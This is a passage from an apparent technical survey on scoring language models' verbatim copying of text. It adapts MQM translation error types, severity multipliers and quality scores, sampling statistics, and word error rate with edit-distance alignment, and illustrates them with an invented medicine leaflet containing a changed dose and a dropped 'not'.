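| Should not have been translated | Extends to the whole text | A Latin phrase put into English |
| Terminology | Becomes substitution | Four names for a lever reduced to one |
| Linguistic conventions, style | Apply only to differences from the source | "comradery" to "camaraderie" |
| Design | Survives if the specification covers layout | A lost line break |
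| Locale convention | Loses its meaning unless the user requests a format | "2012-06-07" to "06/07/2012" |
| Audience appropriateness | Loses its meaning | None |
| Duplication | Needs moving from fluency to addition | A paragraph copied twice |
| Reordering | Needs adding | Two steps of a procedure swapped |
| Truncation | Needs redefining as an early stop | A list of 300 numbers that ends at 220 |
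| Silent normalization | Needs adding | "clinc" to "clinic" |

Evaluators can make most of these changes within MQM's rules. W3C defines a compliant scheme as a subset of MQM's types, with user-defined types added if needed. However, the licence of the 2018 catalogue requires anyone who changes its content to use a different name, so a scheme that redefines addition should not be called MQM. W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* lists updating the framework for generative AI among its purposes, but for evaluating translations, not copies.

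### Agreement among error schemes

Addition, omission and substitution, the three types that remain at the centre of the table, also emerge from a comparison of many schemes. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, reviewed 15 papers that classify content errors. Ten deal with machine translation, two with summaries of ordinary text, one with summaries of computer code and two with turning data into prose. The schemes have between 5 and 45 error types.

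The researchers first merged only categories that were identical in scope, whatever their names, and left out any specific to one task. This gave a hierarchy of 40 types, which they reduced to 15 by also merging similar categories. At the top level, they found "virtually complete agreement" that errors of content divide into omission, addition and substitution, but there was less agreement at lower levels.

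The agreement is looser than that phrase suggests. Huidrom and Belz added the heading "Content Substitution" themselves, for completeness, and placed various existing categories under it. At least four of the 15 schemes don't separate the three types. One treats omissions and additions as a single error, and another counts extra words together with wrong word choices. A third only grades how adequate the translation is. A fourth has categories such as "incorrect number" and "incorrect named entity", which Huidrom and Belz had to enter under all three headings. The schemes are also not independent, since some derive from MQM. The review shows that existing categories fit fairly easily under three headings, but not that 15 groups of researchers arrived at those headings separately.

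Their definitions are still more useful for copying than MQM's, because each includes a repair. An evaluator can fix an omission by adding to the output, an addition by removing part of it, and a substitution by replacing part of it. The definitions also count a wrong rendering of something in the source only as a substitution, not as an omission plus an addition.

At the lower levels, Huidrom and Belz put duplication under addition and reordering under substitution. They also include a type called "should be verbatim", for input that the output should have reproduced word for word but did not. In most text generation this applies only to special cases, such as product names, but in an exact copy it describes every substitution, so it can't distinguish one kind from another. Another type, "error in input", covers mistakes in the output that stem from mistakes in the source. In a copy task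 these are not errors, because the output should reproduce the source's mistakes.

Huidrom and Belz's most helpful step was to take some labels out of the hierarchy. Any omission, addition or substitution can affect a name, a number or a negation, and can be major or minor, so including these labels in the hierarchy would mean repeating them under every heading. Annotators attach them separately instead. They first mark the faulty words in the output and the corresponding words in the source, leaving one side empty for an omission or addition. They then choose a label from the hierarchy, and finally add the separate labels for content and severity. Huidrom and Belz acknowledge that they had not yet tested whether annotators could do this reliably.

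### Transfers to summaries, simplified text and clinical notes

Researchers have applied translation error schemes to source and output in the same language, but mostly for tasks in which the output is supposed to differ from the source.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, adapted MQM to summaries. Their scheme, PolyTope, has eight error types divided between accuracy and fluency. They used it to label the output of ten summarization systems by hand. Systems that select sentences from the source were generally more faithful than systems that write new ones, which is some evidence that copying helps keep summaries faithful.

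"Addition" and "omission" mean different things in PolyTope, an error scheme for summaries, than they do in translation schemes. In the definitions that Huidrom and Belz reproduce from PolyTope, an omission is a missing "key point", because a summary has to leave out most of its source. An addition is an unnecessary passage *from the source*, while content that the source lacks is classed as "inaccuracy extrinsic". A count of additions from PolyTope therefore can't be compared with a count of additions in a copy.

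Extraction output needs to be checked against both the source and the request. If a lawyer asks for three clauses and the model returns four, all word for word, the fourth is not an addition in MQM's sense because it is in the source, but the lawyer didn't ask for it. It is better to record it as an extra item, separate from invented text, because a reader who relies on an invented clause is worse off than one who has to skip a real one.

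Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, came closer to the three basic types. They compared complex sentences with simpler versions and labelled insertions, deletions and substitutions of information, grading each from 0 for a trivial change to 2 for one that lost the main idea. They found errors in both the output of simplification systems and the reference texts of standard datasets, and existing automatic scores did not capture these errors. Good simplification often removes a detail or inserts an explanation, so the annotators needed the grades to separate harmful changes from useful ones. The specification for an exact copy already rules out both kinds of change, so a grade is needed only to measure harm.

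Another difficulty is choosing the denominator, which can be the number of sentences in the output or in the source. In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. The clinicians found hallucinations, meaning content the transcript did not support, in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47 percent). They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 percent).

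The two rates have different denominators because hallucinated sentences appear only in the note and omitted sentences only in the transcript, so their sum or ratio would mean little. The difference matters little in exact copying, where the source and output are about the same length, but in extraction the output may be a hundredth the length of the source. An evaluator measuring extraction should therefore divide omissions by the amount of text the model was supposed to extract, not by the length of the whole document.

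The omission rate also depends on the clinicians' judgement of what belonged in a note, since most of a consultation is left out. The 3.45 percent figure is therefore a poor predictor of the omission rate in copying, where the whole source should be reproduced.

### A dropped "not"

The four changes in the invented leaflet are harder to classify than they seem. Changing "Do not take with alcohol" to "Do take with alcohol" is an omission, because a word is missing. It also reverses the instruction, and most existing schemes classify it by that effect.

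MQM's 2018 catalogue uses nearly the same case as its example of a mistranslation. A warning against giving more than 200 mg of a medicine loses its negation and becomes an instruction to exceed 200 mg. PolyTope has a separate category for a positive statement that replaces a negative one, or the reverse. Asgari and colleagues treated negation as a kind of hallucination, and it accounted for about 30 percent of the hallucinations they found. Under Huidrom and Belz's definitions, the lost negation is an omission because adding a word repairs it, and the change in negation also gets a separate label.

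Translators have a good reason to call a lost negation a "mistranslation" rather than an omission. French usually puts two negative words around the verb and German often negates the noun, so there may be no single word whose absence caused the error. When a copy loses a negation, there is such a word, and a program can locate where it is missing. Huidrom and Belz's solution, which labels the operation as an omission and the affected content as a negation, therefore suits copying best.

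Recording content and operation separately also makes it possible to count similar harms together. A model can reverse an instruction by dropping "not", by inserting it, or by changing "never" to "always". *Critical error categories and examples*, a guide to serious translation errors, similarly explains that a translation can endanger a reader by introducing, deleting or mistranslating content. In one of its examples, "Wash your hands" becomes "Shake hands". An evaluator can search by content to count the instructions a model reversed, or by operation to find out whether the model tends to lose words.

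### "5" to "50"

The altered dose is an addition if errors are counted in characters, because the model inserted a zero, and a substitution of "50" for "5" if they are counted in words. Someone could also record it as an omission of "5" and an addition of "50", which would double the number of errors and probably the penalty.

Writing "50" for the leaflet's "5" is one substitution. The repair test alone doesn't rule out an addition, since removing the zero would restore the dose. But Huidrom and Belz count something as an addition only if it is not a faulty rendering of something in the source, and "50" is plainly a faulty rendering of "5".

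To classify errors consistently, an evaluator should fix the smallest unit in advance, and for most documents that should be a whole word or a whole number. The change from "11:30" to ":30" in the DAISY tests is then also a substitution, although the model only left out characters. Changing "unsafe" to "safe" is a substitution for the same reason, while leaving out "mg" altogether is an omission. Random keys and program code may need characters as the unit, because a single wrong character can make them useless.

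Larger replacements are harder to classify. Suppose that "Store below 25 degrees" becomes "Keep out of reach of children". The new sentence stands where the old one did, so by position it is a substitution. Huidrom and Belz instead ask whether the new content is *intended* to convey the old. It doesn't seem to be, so they would probably count an omission and an addition. Because evaluators can observe position but not intent, position is the better rule for copying, provided that they also record the number of source words lost (four) and output words gained (six). Anyone who prefers to count two errors can then recalculate.

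Reordering can be as harmful as any substitution. If "The tenant shall pay the landlord" becomes "The landlord shall pay the tenant", the copy contains the same words, so a program that only checks which words are present finds no error. A word-by-word comparison counts two substitutions. It is most informative to record the error as one reordering that changes who has to pay.

Silent normalization can't be a fourth operation beside the other three, because it can take the form of any of them. Changing "theme" to "them" is a substitution. Deleting the second word of "the the" is an omission, and supplying a missing closing quotation mark is an addition. It works better as a separate yes-or-no label for whether the change corrected a fault in the source. The leaflet's four changes then look like this:

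| Change | Operation | Content affected | Corrects a fault in the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 mg" to "50 mg" | Substitution | Number | No |
| "Do not take" to "Do take" | Omission | Negation | No |
| "clinc" to "clinic" | Substitution | Spelling only | Yes |
| "Always drink plenty of water" | Addition | Instruction | No |

A comparison program can fill in the operation column by itself, and simple lists of digits and negative words would help it fill in the content column. The last column needs a person who knows the material, because a spelling checker would probably accept a change from "denturist" to "dentist" just as it would accept one from "clinc" to "clinic".

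## Severity levels and quality scores

Labelling the leaflet's four changes by operation and content doesn't show whether the copy is safe to give to a patient. Translation evaluators grade each error by the harm it does, assign it penalty points, and convert the total into a score with a pass mark. The same method can be used to score a copy, but a long text can pass even if it contains a dangerous error.

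### Four levels of harm

An error's *severity* is how much it harms the use of the text. In their 2024 account of MQM scoring, Lommel and colleagues describe four severity levels. Each has a default multiplier, the number of penalty points for one error at that level.

| Severity | Multiplier | Meaning | Example in a copied leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or a fault the translator did not cause | A curly quotation mark made straight |
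| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is | "clinc" to "clinic" |
| Major | 5 | Serious effect on use, for instance through a significant change of meaning | An added sentence of advice |
| Critical | 25 | The whole text becomes unfit for its purpose, or someone risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | "5 mg" to "50 mg" |

A major error counts five times as much as a minor one, and some evidence supports that ratio. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a method in which annotators mark the errors in a translation and also give it an overall score. Penalty totals matched the overall scores best when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one. This ratio reflects how annotators judge quality, which isn't the same as how much harm a reader suffers.

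The 25 points for a critical error are more of a convention. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for machine translation, keeps them, but *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 10. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) has no critical level, though it assigns 25 points to a passage too garbled to annotate and 0.1 to a minor punctuation error. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500, so a critical error counts ten times as much as a major one.

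### Scoring the leaflet

The altered dose and the dropped "not" are critical errors because following either instruction could seriously harm a patient. The added sentence about water is a major error, and the corrected typo is a minor one. The total is 25 + 25 + 5 + 1 = 56 points.

MQM's formulas turn this total into a score. Suppose the client allows 10 penalty points per thousand words and sets the pass mark at 90:

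| Quantity | Formula | Leaflet (2,000 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute penalty total | Sum of number of errors × severity multiplier × error type weight | 56 |
| Penalty per thousand words | Absolute penalty total × 1,000 ÷ word count | 28 |
| Raw score | 100 − (100 × absolute penalty total ÷ word count) | 97.2 |
| Scaling factor | (100 − pass mark) ÷ points allowed per thousand words | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 |
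| Calibrated score | 100 − (penalty per thousand words × scaling factor) | 72 |

The error type weight lets a client penalize some types of error more than others, such as accuracy errors over style errors in a legal text. Here, every type has a weight of 1.

Lommel and colleagues describe a raw score as the portion of the text that is free of errors, but that no longer holds once errors carry different penalties. The copy of the leaflet has a raw score of 97.2, although it preserves 99.85 percent of the words. Papers also calculate raw scores differently. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, give an example that subtracts the penalty per thousand words instead of per hundred, which would make the leaflet's raw score 72.

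Calibration makes scores easier to interpret, because raw pass marks cluster near 100 and differ between kinds of text. Lommel and colleagues give the example of one client who allows 5 penalty points per thousand words in a legal translation, a raw pass mark of 99.5, and another who allows 28 in technical help that users write for each other, a raw pass mark of 97.2. Calibration lets both clients use a pass mark of 90. The MQM Council, the volunteer group that maintains the framework, gave this comparability as a main reason for the change in its announcement on Slator.

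The leaflet's raw score happens to equal the pass mark for technical help. The copy with the tenfold dose would therefore pass under that tolerance, but it scores only 72 when the client allows 10 points.

The leaflet still fails under the stricter tolerance if its errors are graded in other defensible ways. Treating the typo correction as neutral raises the score to 72.5. Treating the advice about water as critical, because some patients have to limit their fluids, lowers it to 62. Deducting 10 points for a critical error instead of 25 gives a score of 87, which is still below the pass mark.

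An allowance of 10 points per thousand words is also generous for copying, since ordinary copy-and-paste makes no errors. Lommel and colleagues quote an organisation that set its tolerance by checking how many errors had usually led evaluators to reject past translations. There is no such record of accepted and rejected work for copying by language models.

### Dilution by length

If the same four errors occur in a 20,000-word document, the penalty falls to 2.8 points per thousand words. The calibrated score rises to 97.2 and the document passes comfortably, although the altered passage is just as dangerous to a patient who reads it.

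The allowance grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a 20,000-word copy can receive 200 points, the equivalent of eight critical errors, and still pass. Any text of 2,500 words or more can pass with one critical error if it has no other errors.

Dividing by length is reasonable for faults that recur throughout a text. One misplaced comma per page is about as annoying in a pamphlet as in a book. But errors in long copies can be sparse and severe, as Laban and colleagues found in their document-editing tests. Correct text elsewhere doesn't help a reader who relies on the one wrong instruction.

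Annotators may not adjust for length when they give a passage an overall score. In *Error Span Annotation*, plain error totals matched annotators' overall scores better than totals divided by passage length did. The passages were short, so this is only weak evidence of how people would judge a 20,000-word document.

Adding up points distorts scores in a different way, because many trivial changes can outweigh a few serious ones. Equalify Reflow altered about 260 quotation marks in the DAISY Consortium's tests, which adds about 260 penalty points if each counts as one. Mistral OCR's changes of "Portapique" to "Portuguese" add at most 125 points per run, even if every one is graded critical. An evaluator can avoid this by grading the quotation mark changes as neutral, or by penalizing a repeated change only once per text.

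### Failing a text for one critical error

Many evaluation systems fail a text for a single critical error, whatever its score. A critical error is one that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, however much of the rest is correct, so passing the text would contradict the evaluator's own grading of the error.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) measures how much difference the rule makes. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translate twenty passages of about 215 words by the ancient physician Galen. Experts graded the 60 translations with the multipliers 0, 1, 5 and 25, and a translation passed if it scored at least 87.

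| Work by Galen | Pass rate on score alone | Pass rate if one critical error fails a passage |
|---|---|---|
| *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, a book of recipes | 63.3% | 43.3% |

Nine translations went from pass to fail. A 215-word passage could pass with a critical error because one such error takes off about 11.6 points and leaves 88.4, just above the pass mark of 87. The researchers had chosen that mark after inspecting the scores. A slightly higher one would have caught most of these cases without a special rule, but no fixed mark would do so for texts of every length.

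The researchers suggest that scoring without the rule may suit experts who can recognise and repair an isolated critical error. Readers of a copied leaflet are less able to do this, because they usually don't have the original and the copy looks normal.

The rule doesn't distinguish one critical error from thirteen, the number GPT-5 made in a single Galen passage. Evaluators should therefore report the number of critical errors beside the verdict. Longer texts will also fail more often because they offer more chances for an error. If a model made critical errors at random, averaging one per 50,000 words, about 86 percent of its 100,000-word copies would fail. That is the right result for someone who will rely on the whole book, but the number of critical errors per 100,000 words is more informative for comparing two models.

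A failed copy usually takes less work to correct than a failed translation. Once a program has found that a dose of "5" was copied as "50", a person can fix it in seconds.

### The non-linear model

The MQM Council addresses dilution differently, by letting the error allowance grow more slowly than the text. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose evaluators would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation. A proportional limit would fail a seven-page sample at about seven such errors, but the evaluators wanted to fail it at three or four.

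Gladkoff, Han and Gasova surveyed quality managers at three large institutions. They asked how many minor errors would be acceptable in texts of one to twenty pages and told the managers to answer by intuition, without calculating. At one institution, the answers were two errors in two pages, five in five pages, seven in ten pages and eight in twenty. The researchers fitted such answers with a logarithmic curve:

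*E*(*x*) = *a* ln(1 + *bx*)

*x* is the number of words, *E*(*x*) is the number of penalty points allowed, *a* sets the height of the curve and *b* sets how soon it flattens. The curve accounts for about 94 percent of the variation in that institution's answers, compared with 4 percent for a strictly proportional rule. A straight line that doesn't have to start at zero would account for about 78 percent, so the case for a logarithm is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

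In the researchers' worked example, *b* is 0.00288. Keeping that value and allowing 10 points at 1,000 words makes *a* about 7.38, with these results for the leaflet's 56 points:

| Length in words | Points allowed, proportional | Points allowed, logarithmic | Verdict on 56 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 14 | Fails both |
| 5,000 | 50 | 20 | Fails both |
| 20,000 | 200 | 30 | Passes the proportional rule, fails the logarithmic one |

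The non-linear model therefore rates the long document correctly, but it solves only part of the problem. A single critical error adds 25 penalty points, so any text longer than about 10,000 words would still pass with one. The survey also covered only texts of up to twenty pages, or about 5,000 words, so applying the curve to 20,000 words extrapolates far beyond the survey data.

The model does better with minor errors, which were the main subject of the survey. Gladkoff and colleagues cite a 5,000-word marketing translation with 23 minor errors that expert reviewers rejected, although it passed under the proportional rule. The curve allowed 16 minor errors, so the translation would have failed. They acknowledge that major and critical errors may need separate rules.

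The psychological explanations for the curve are less convincing than the survey. Lommel and colleagues propose that readers who have met several errors become more alert to the next. Gladkoff and colleagues add an analogy with the senses, in which each error makes less of an impression than the one before. On its own, that would make readers more forgiving as errors mount up, not less. Neither explanation applies to a patient who reads only one error, a wrong dose.

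### Why small samples mislead

Checking a translation is slow, so evaluators usually grade a sample and assume that the rest is similar. Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*, calculated how far off this can be. They assumed that each sentence either contains an error or doesn't, with the same probability *p* throughout. For a sample of *n* sentences, the 95 percent margin of error is then

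±1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

In one example, a good translation has about one error per page, or 7 per hundred sentences. If an evaluator checks a single page and finds one error, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about three per page. Narrowing the margin to 2 errors per hundred sentences requires checking 625 sentences, or roughly 10,000 words.

Lommel and colleagues recommend more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, for a stable rating. They base this on a simulation in the 2022 study of how much editing a translation needs, where the margin of error widened quickly in smaller samples. The boundary is not sharp, and by the formula above, a rate of 7 errors per hundred is still uncertain by about 3.5 in either direction with 200 sentences.

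The MQM Council advises against scoring samples of fewer than about 250 words. For these, it recommends statistical quality control, a set of methods from manufacturing for estimating the risk of accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and evenly spread. Lommel and colleagues say that neither is true of texts in general, since one error can trigger another and some parts of a text are harder than others. Gladkoff and colleagues call an even spread the best case, because finding clusters of errors may require checking everything. The Galen translations had such clusters, with three of the ten passages from the book of recipes containing 86 percent of that book's critical errors.

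Copying errors can cluster even more. When a model stops early, a sample from the opening pages will miss the omission. The leaflet's four errors all fall within one 20-word passage. Suppose an evaluator divides the 2,000 words into four equal parts, with the passage entirely inside one of them, and scores one part at random. Three times out of four, the sample has no errors and scores 100. Otherwise it has all 56 points in 500 words and scores −12. The four possible scores average 72, the same as the whole leaflet's score, but none of them is close to 72.

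### Comparing the whole text

When software can compare every word of a copy with its source, evaluators don't need a minimum sample size to judge that copy. Lommel and colleagues exempt a short text from their limit if the evaluator checks all of it. A full comparison also has no margin of error from sampling, and the errors don't have to be independent or evenly spread, because evaluators don't have to estimate errors in text they haven't checked.

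A full comparison also removes one reason for dividing error counts by length, which is that a sample only lets an evaluator estimate how densely errors occur. An evaluator with the full list of differences can report, for example, that the document contains two critical errors and where they are. Rates remain useful for comparing performance on documents of different lengths.

Any claim about the model's next copy still requires sampling, because errors can vary from run to run, as Equalify Reflow's did. The sample now consists of documents and runs instead of sentences. If a model makes no critical errors in 100 independently chosen documents, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 3 percent of documents.

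The comparison also needs a reliable source text. If a scanned page has none, someone has to check the output against the image, and sampling may again be the only practical method. People also have to grade the differences the software finds. If there are thousands, they can grade identical changes together and sample the rest, but they should look at every change to a number, name or negation, since a sample could easily miss a serious one.

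### Severity when the use is unknown

MQM defines an error's severity by the text's intended purpose, which the client usually states in professional translation. ISO 5060 takes the same approach. Balbo writes in *ISO 5060:2024*, an article for a translation trade association, that the standard lets providers and clients decide which errors are critical, such as a single wrong number in a medical translation. The University of Geneva's Transius centre also grades errors by context and purpose, so even a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage.

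A user who types "copy this leaflet" may not say what the copy is for. Correcting "clinc" is a minor error at most if the user is a patient, but it could be critical if the user is a historian studying misprints. Rating the correction as critical instead of minor would raise the total from 56 to 80 points and lower the calibrated score from 72 to 60, although the output is identical.

The person who will use the copy has the best claim to decide how severe an error is, since that person bears the harm. If the evaluator can't ask the user, a sensible default is to assume the document's ordinary use. Most people read a medicine leaflet to find out how to take the medicine, so a changed dose is critical unless the user says otherwise. Many documents have no such obvious use. For example, a table of numbers could be practice data for a student or settings for a machine.

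Basing the initial grade on the content affected is a better default than assuming the worst possible use. Assuming the worst would be safer but less informative, because almost any changed digit could be critical to somebody. Changes to numbers, names, negations and instructions could start as major, and changes to spelling alone as minor. An evaluator would then raise the grade to critical if the document shows what is at stake, as with a dose or a payment, and lower it if the user's purpose makes the change harmless.

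A public test of language models has no client, so its designers have to take on this role. They should write down the assumed use and the starting grades before they see any outputs. Two evaluators may still grade the same change differently, so the designers should publish the list of changes with their content labels as well as the final score. A hospital or an archive could then apply its own grades to the same outputs.

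## Word error rate and edit distance

Before a program can list the differences between a copy and its source, it must match the words that correspond. In the leaflet's faulty passage, the sixth word is "not" in the source and "take" in the output. A program that compared the texts position by position would report an error there and at almost every later word, although the model dropped only one word.

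Word error rate has long been the standard score in speech recognition, where transcripts also gain, lose and change words. It is now common in tests of copying by language models. It counts these changes well but doesn't measure what they mean.

### Alignment and edit distance

An *alignment* pairs words from two texts without changing their order. A pair of identical words is a match, and a pair of different words is a substitution. A source word with no partner is a deletion, which translators would call an omission. An output word with no partner is an insertion, or addition.

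*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one text into the other. Trying every possible alignment would take far too long, so the program starts with the first few words and builds up. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the edit distance between the first *i* words of the source and the first *j* words of the output. Turning *i* words into nothing takes *i* deletions, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, and for the same reason *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value is the smallest of these three:

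- *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, which deletes source word *i*
- *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, which inserts output word *j*
- *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*, which pairs the two words, where *c* is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ

For "Do not take" in the source and "Do take" in the output, the values are:

| Source ↓ / Output → | (nothing) | Do | take |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Do | 1 | 0 | 1 |
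| not | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| take | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell holds the edit distance, which is 1. To find the edit, the program retraces the choices that led to that cell. It matched "take" with "take", so it steps back to the cell for "not" and "Do". That cell holds 1 because the program matched "Do" with "Do" and then deleted "not".

### Word and character error rates

*Word error rate* (WER) divides the number of edits by the length of the source:

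WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions in the shortest alignment, and *N* is the number of words in the source. *Character error rate* (CER) uses the same formula but counts characters instead of words.

| Change in the leaflet | Word edits | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| "5" to "50" | 1 substitution | 1 |
| Dropped "not" | 1 deletion | 4, with a space |
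| "clinc" to "clinic" | 1 substitution | 1 |
| "Always drink plenty of water." | 5 insertions | 30, with spaces and full stop |
| Total | 8 | 36 |

The passage has 20 words, so eight word edits give a WER of 8 ÷ 20, or 40 percent. Its CER, measured over 99 characters, is 36 percent. Over the whole 2,000-word leaflet, the same eight edits give a WER of 0.4 percent.

Some researchers prefer a score that rises with quality. Lee and colleagues use normalized edit similarity, which is 1 minus the character edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The faulty passage has 127 characters and an edit distance of 36, so its similarity to the source is 1 − 36 ÷ 127, or 0.717. If the whole leaflet has 10,000 characters and no other errors, its similarity is 0.996.

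The added sentence is harmless to most patients, but it counts five times as much as the dropped "not" because it has five words. MQM penalties have the opposite ratio, with 25 points for the "not" and 5 for the sentence. Counting characters is even worse, because the sentence then gets 30 times the weight of the tenfold dose.

WER also treats additions and omissions unequally. Omissions alone can't push WER above 100 percent, because a model can't omit more than the whole source, but additions can, as the textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* points out. A model that copied the 20-word passage perfectly and then added 60 words of its own would score 300 percent, three times the score of a model that returned nothing.

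According to the chapter, it would be better to give a word like "Tuesday" more weight than "of", but researchers have not found a weighting that works for every application. Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* that recent improvements in WER often come from common words that carry little meaning. Mistakes in names and technical terms matter more but barely affect the average.

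The Uruguayan archive study, *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found the same problem in scanned documents. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, the best vision-language model by WER, had a median WER of 5 percent per page, compared with 22 to 62 percent for the four traditional programs. But vision-language models sometimes replaced one country or person with another, which counts as only a word or two of error. Traditional programs more often produce visible garble, which raises WER more but is less misleading to readers.

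A mean error rate can also make errors look evenly spread across pages when they are concentrated in a few. Qwen's median CER was 1.7 percent, but its mean was 11.2 percent, which suggests that most pages were nearly perfect and a few had very high error rates.

### Equally short alignments

Two texts often have several alignments with the same number of edits. Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, give the example of turning "string" into "align". This takes five edits, but there are ten ways to choose them.

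In an example from Borgholt and colleagues, a speaker says "some things are worth noting" and a speech recognizer writes "something worth nothing period". The minimum number of errors is five, and eleven alignments reach it. Five of them delete one of the speaker's words and substitute the other four, so even "worth" counts as an error. The other six match "worth" correctly and have two substitutions, two deletions and an insertion. WER is 100 percent either way, but the number of omissions is one or two depending on which alignment the scoring program returns.

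This matters for anyone who uses an alignment to label errors by type. An isolated change, such as the dropped "not", has only one sensible alignment. When several changes are adjacent, the labels can be arbitrary even though the total is right.

One remedy is to compare characters as well as words. Borgholt and colleagues' program does this and can pair two source words with two parts of one output word, so it recognizes that "something" came from "some things". To compare methods, they devised a score for how closely the paired pieces resemble each other. On one English dataset, their program scored 79 percent and ordinary word alignment scored 59 percent. They had no human-made alignments to check against, but two experts who compared 124 examples modestly preferred the program to its closest competitor.

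Moe and Roald suggest merging neighbouring edits, which reduces the ten alignments of "string" and "align" to four. Merging is usually better for copying, because an evaluator can see the whole altered stretch beside its source and doesn't need to know which word replaced which.

*Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) warns that the shortest alignment may be implausible for long stretches of speech. In a copied text, this would mostly affect rewritten passages. If a model paraphrases a paragraph, the program may match an "of" in one version with an unrelated "of" in the other, and report scattered small errors even though the model replaced the whole paragraph.

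### Moved text

An alignment keeps words in order, so it cannot represent a move. Suppose a model copies the leaflet passage perfectly except that it moves "Store below 25 degrees" to the end. The shortest alignment deletes the four words from their old place and inserts them at the new one. That makes eight edits and a WER of 40 percent, the same as for the copy with the tenfold dose.

A second pass can correct most cases where moved text is counted as both a deletion and an insertion. After aligning the texts, a program can search for deleted stretches that reappear word for word among the insertions and report each pair as one move. It should ignore very short stretches, since a deleted "the" will nearly always turn up somewhere else.

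### Normalization before scoring

Most programs *normalize* both texts before comparing them, to keep trivial differences from counting as errors. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition*, typical rules for English delete notes in brackets, standardize "um" and "uh", treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, write numbers and dates in a single form, and unify British and American spelling.

These rules make sense for speech, because a listener can't hear whether a speaker meant "100" or "one hundred". But a copy task starts from written text, so any of these rules may hide a change that the specification forbids.

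Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, describe the basic normalizer that OpenAI published with Whisper, its speech recognition model. It lowercases text, replaces punctuation and symbols with spaces, merges repeated spaces, and deletes anything inside brackets or parentheses. A copy that shortened "Swallow whole (do not crush)" to "Swallow whole" would therefore score as perfect, as would one that changed "−5 degrees" to "5 degrees". A normalizer that removes punctuation without leaving a space is more dangerous, because it turns "2.5 mg" into "25 mg".

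Normalization can also create errors. In one of Kacprzak and Fraś's examples, the reference transcript reads "One hundred, two, one, one." and the program writes "100, 2, 1, 1." Whisper's English rules merge the reference into the single number 10211 but leave the program's version as four separate words, so this correct transcript gets a WER of 400 percent.

The choice of rules can even change which system has the lower WER. Kacprzak and Fraś tested Whisper on English parliamentary recordings with and without a prompt that encouraged it to write numbers as words. Against a reference that also had numbers as words, the WER was 8.38 percent with the prompt and 8.46 percent without it. After the researchers converted the numbers in all the texts to digits, the WER was 8.36 percent with the prompt and 7.87 percent without it.

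Scoring programs also differ in what they count as a word. Moe and Roald ran the same transcripts of 378 historical pages through six programs that calculate WER, and the results ranged from 34 to 51 percent. One program doesn't treat a line break as the end of a word, so it counts the words on either side as one. Another silently treats certain similar-looking characters as equal. Published WERs are therefore hard to compare unless each comes with its rules for normalizing and splitting the text.

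The best solution is to choose what the scoring program ignores according to the specification. *Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026) does this for speech. Its 3,210 test items each contain a recording, an instruction about format and the transcript that would satisfy that instruction. If the instruction concerns capitals, the program keeps them when scoring. On those items, the model Canary-Qwen had a WER of 3.6 percent under standard normalization and 10.1 percent when capitals and punctuation counted. Giving the model the instruction hardly changed the second figure, so it was evidently not following the instruction, which the standard score would not have shown.

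For an exact copy, the program should ignore almost no differences. The Uruguayan study is a reasonable model. It removed formatting marks that some systems add and merged repeated spaces, but kept capitals, accents, punctuation, hyphens and line breaks. It is also nearly always safe to standardize how accented letters are stored. Computers can store "Å" either as one character or as an "A" followed by a ring, and the two look identical, so Moe and Roald convert both to the shorter form before comparing.

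### FaithC4

Lee and colleagues combined WER with a way of sorting errors to find out whether models misread faulty text or correct it. Their test, FaithC4, has 1,455 single-page documents (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean). The English pages average about 600 words.

The researchers altered each page in up to three ways, changing about 5 percent of the characters each time:

- **Scrambling** the letters inside a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd"
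- **Similar-looking letters**, so that it becomes "stsndord"
- **Random letters**, so that it becomes "xkpmewqi"

The Chinese pages were not scrambled, because Chinese has no spaces between words, and they were scored by character error rate (CER). On the other pages, the altered text is the source, so a model that restores the original word "standard" makes an error.

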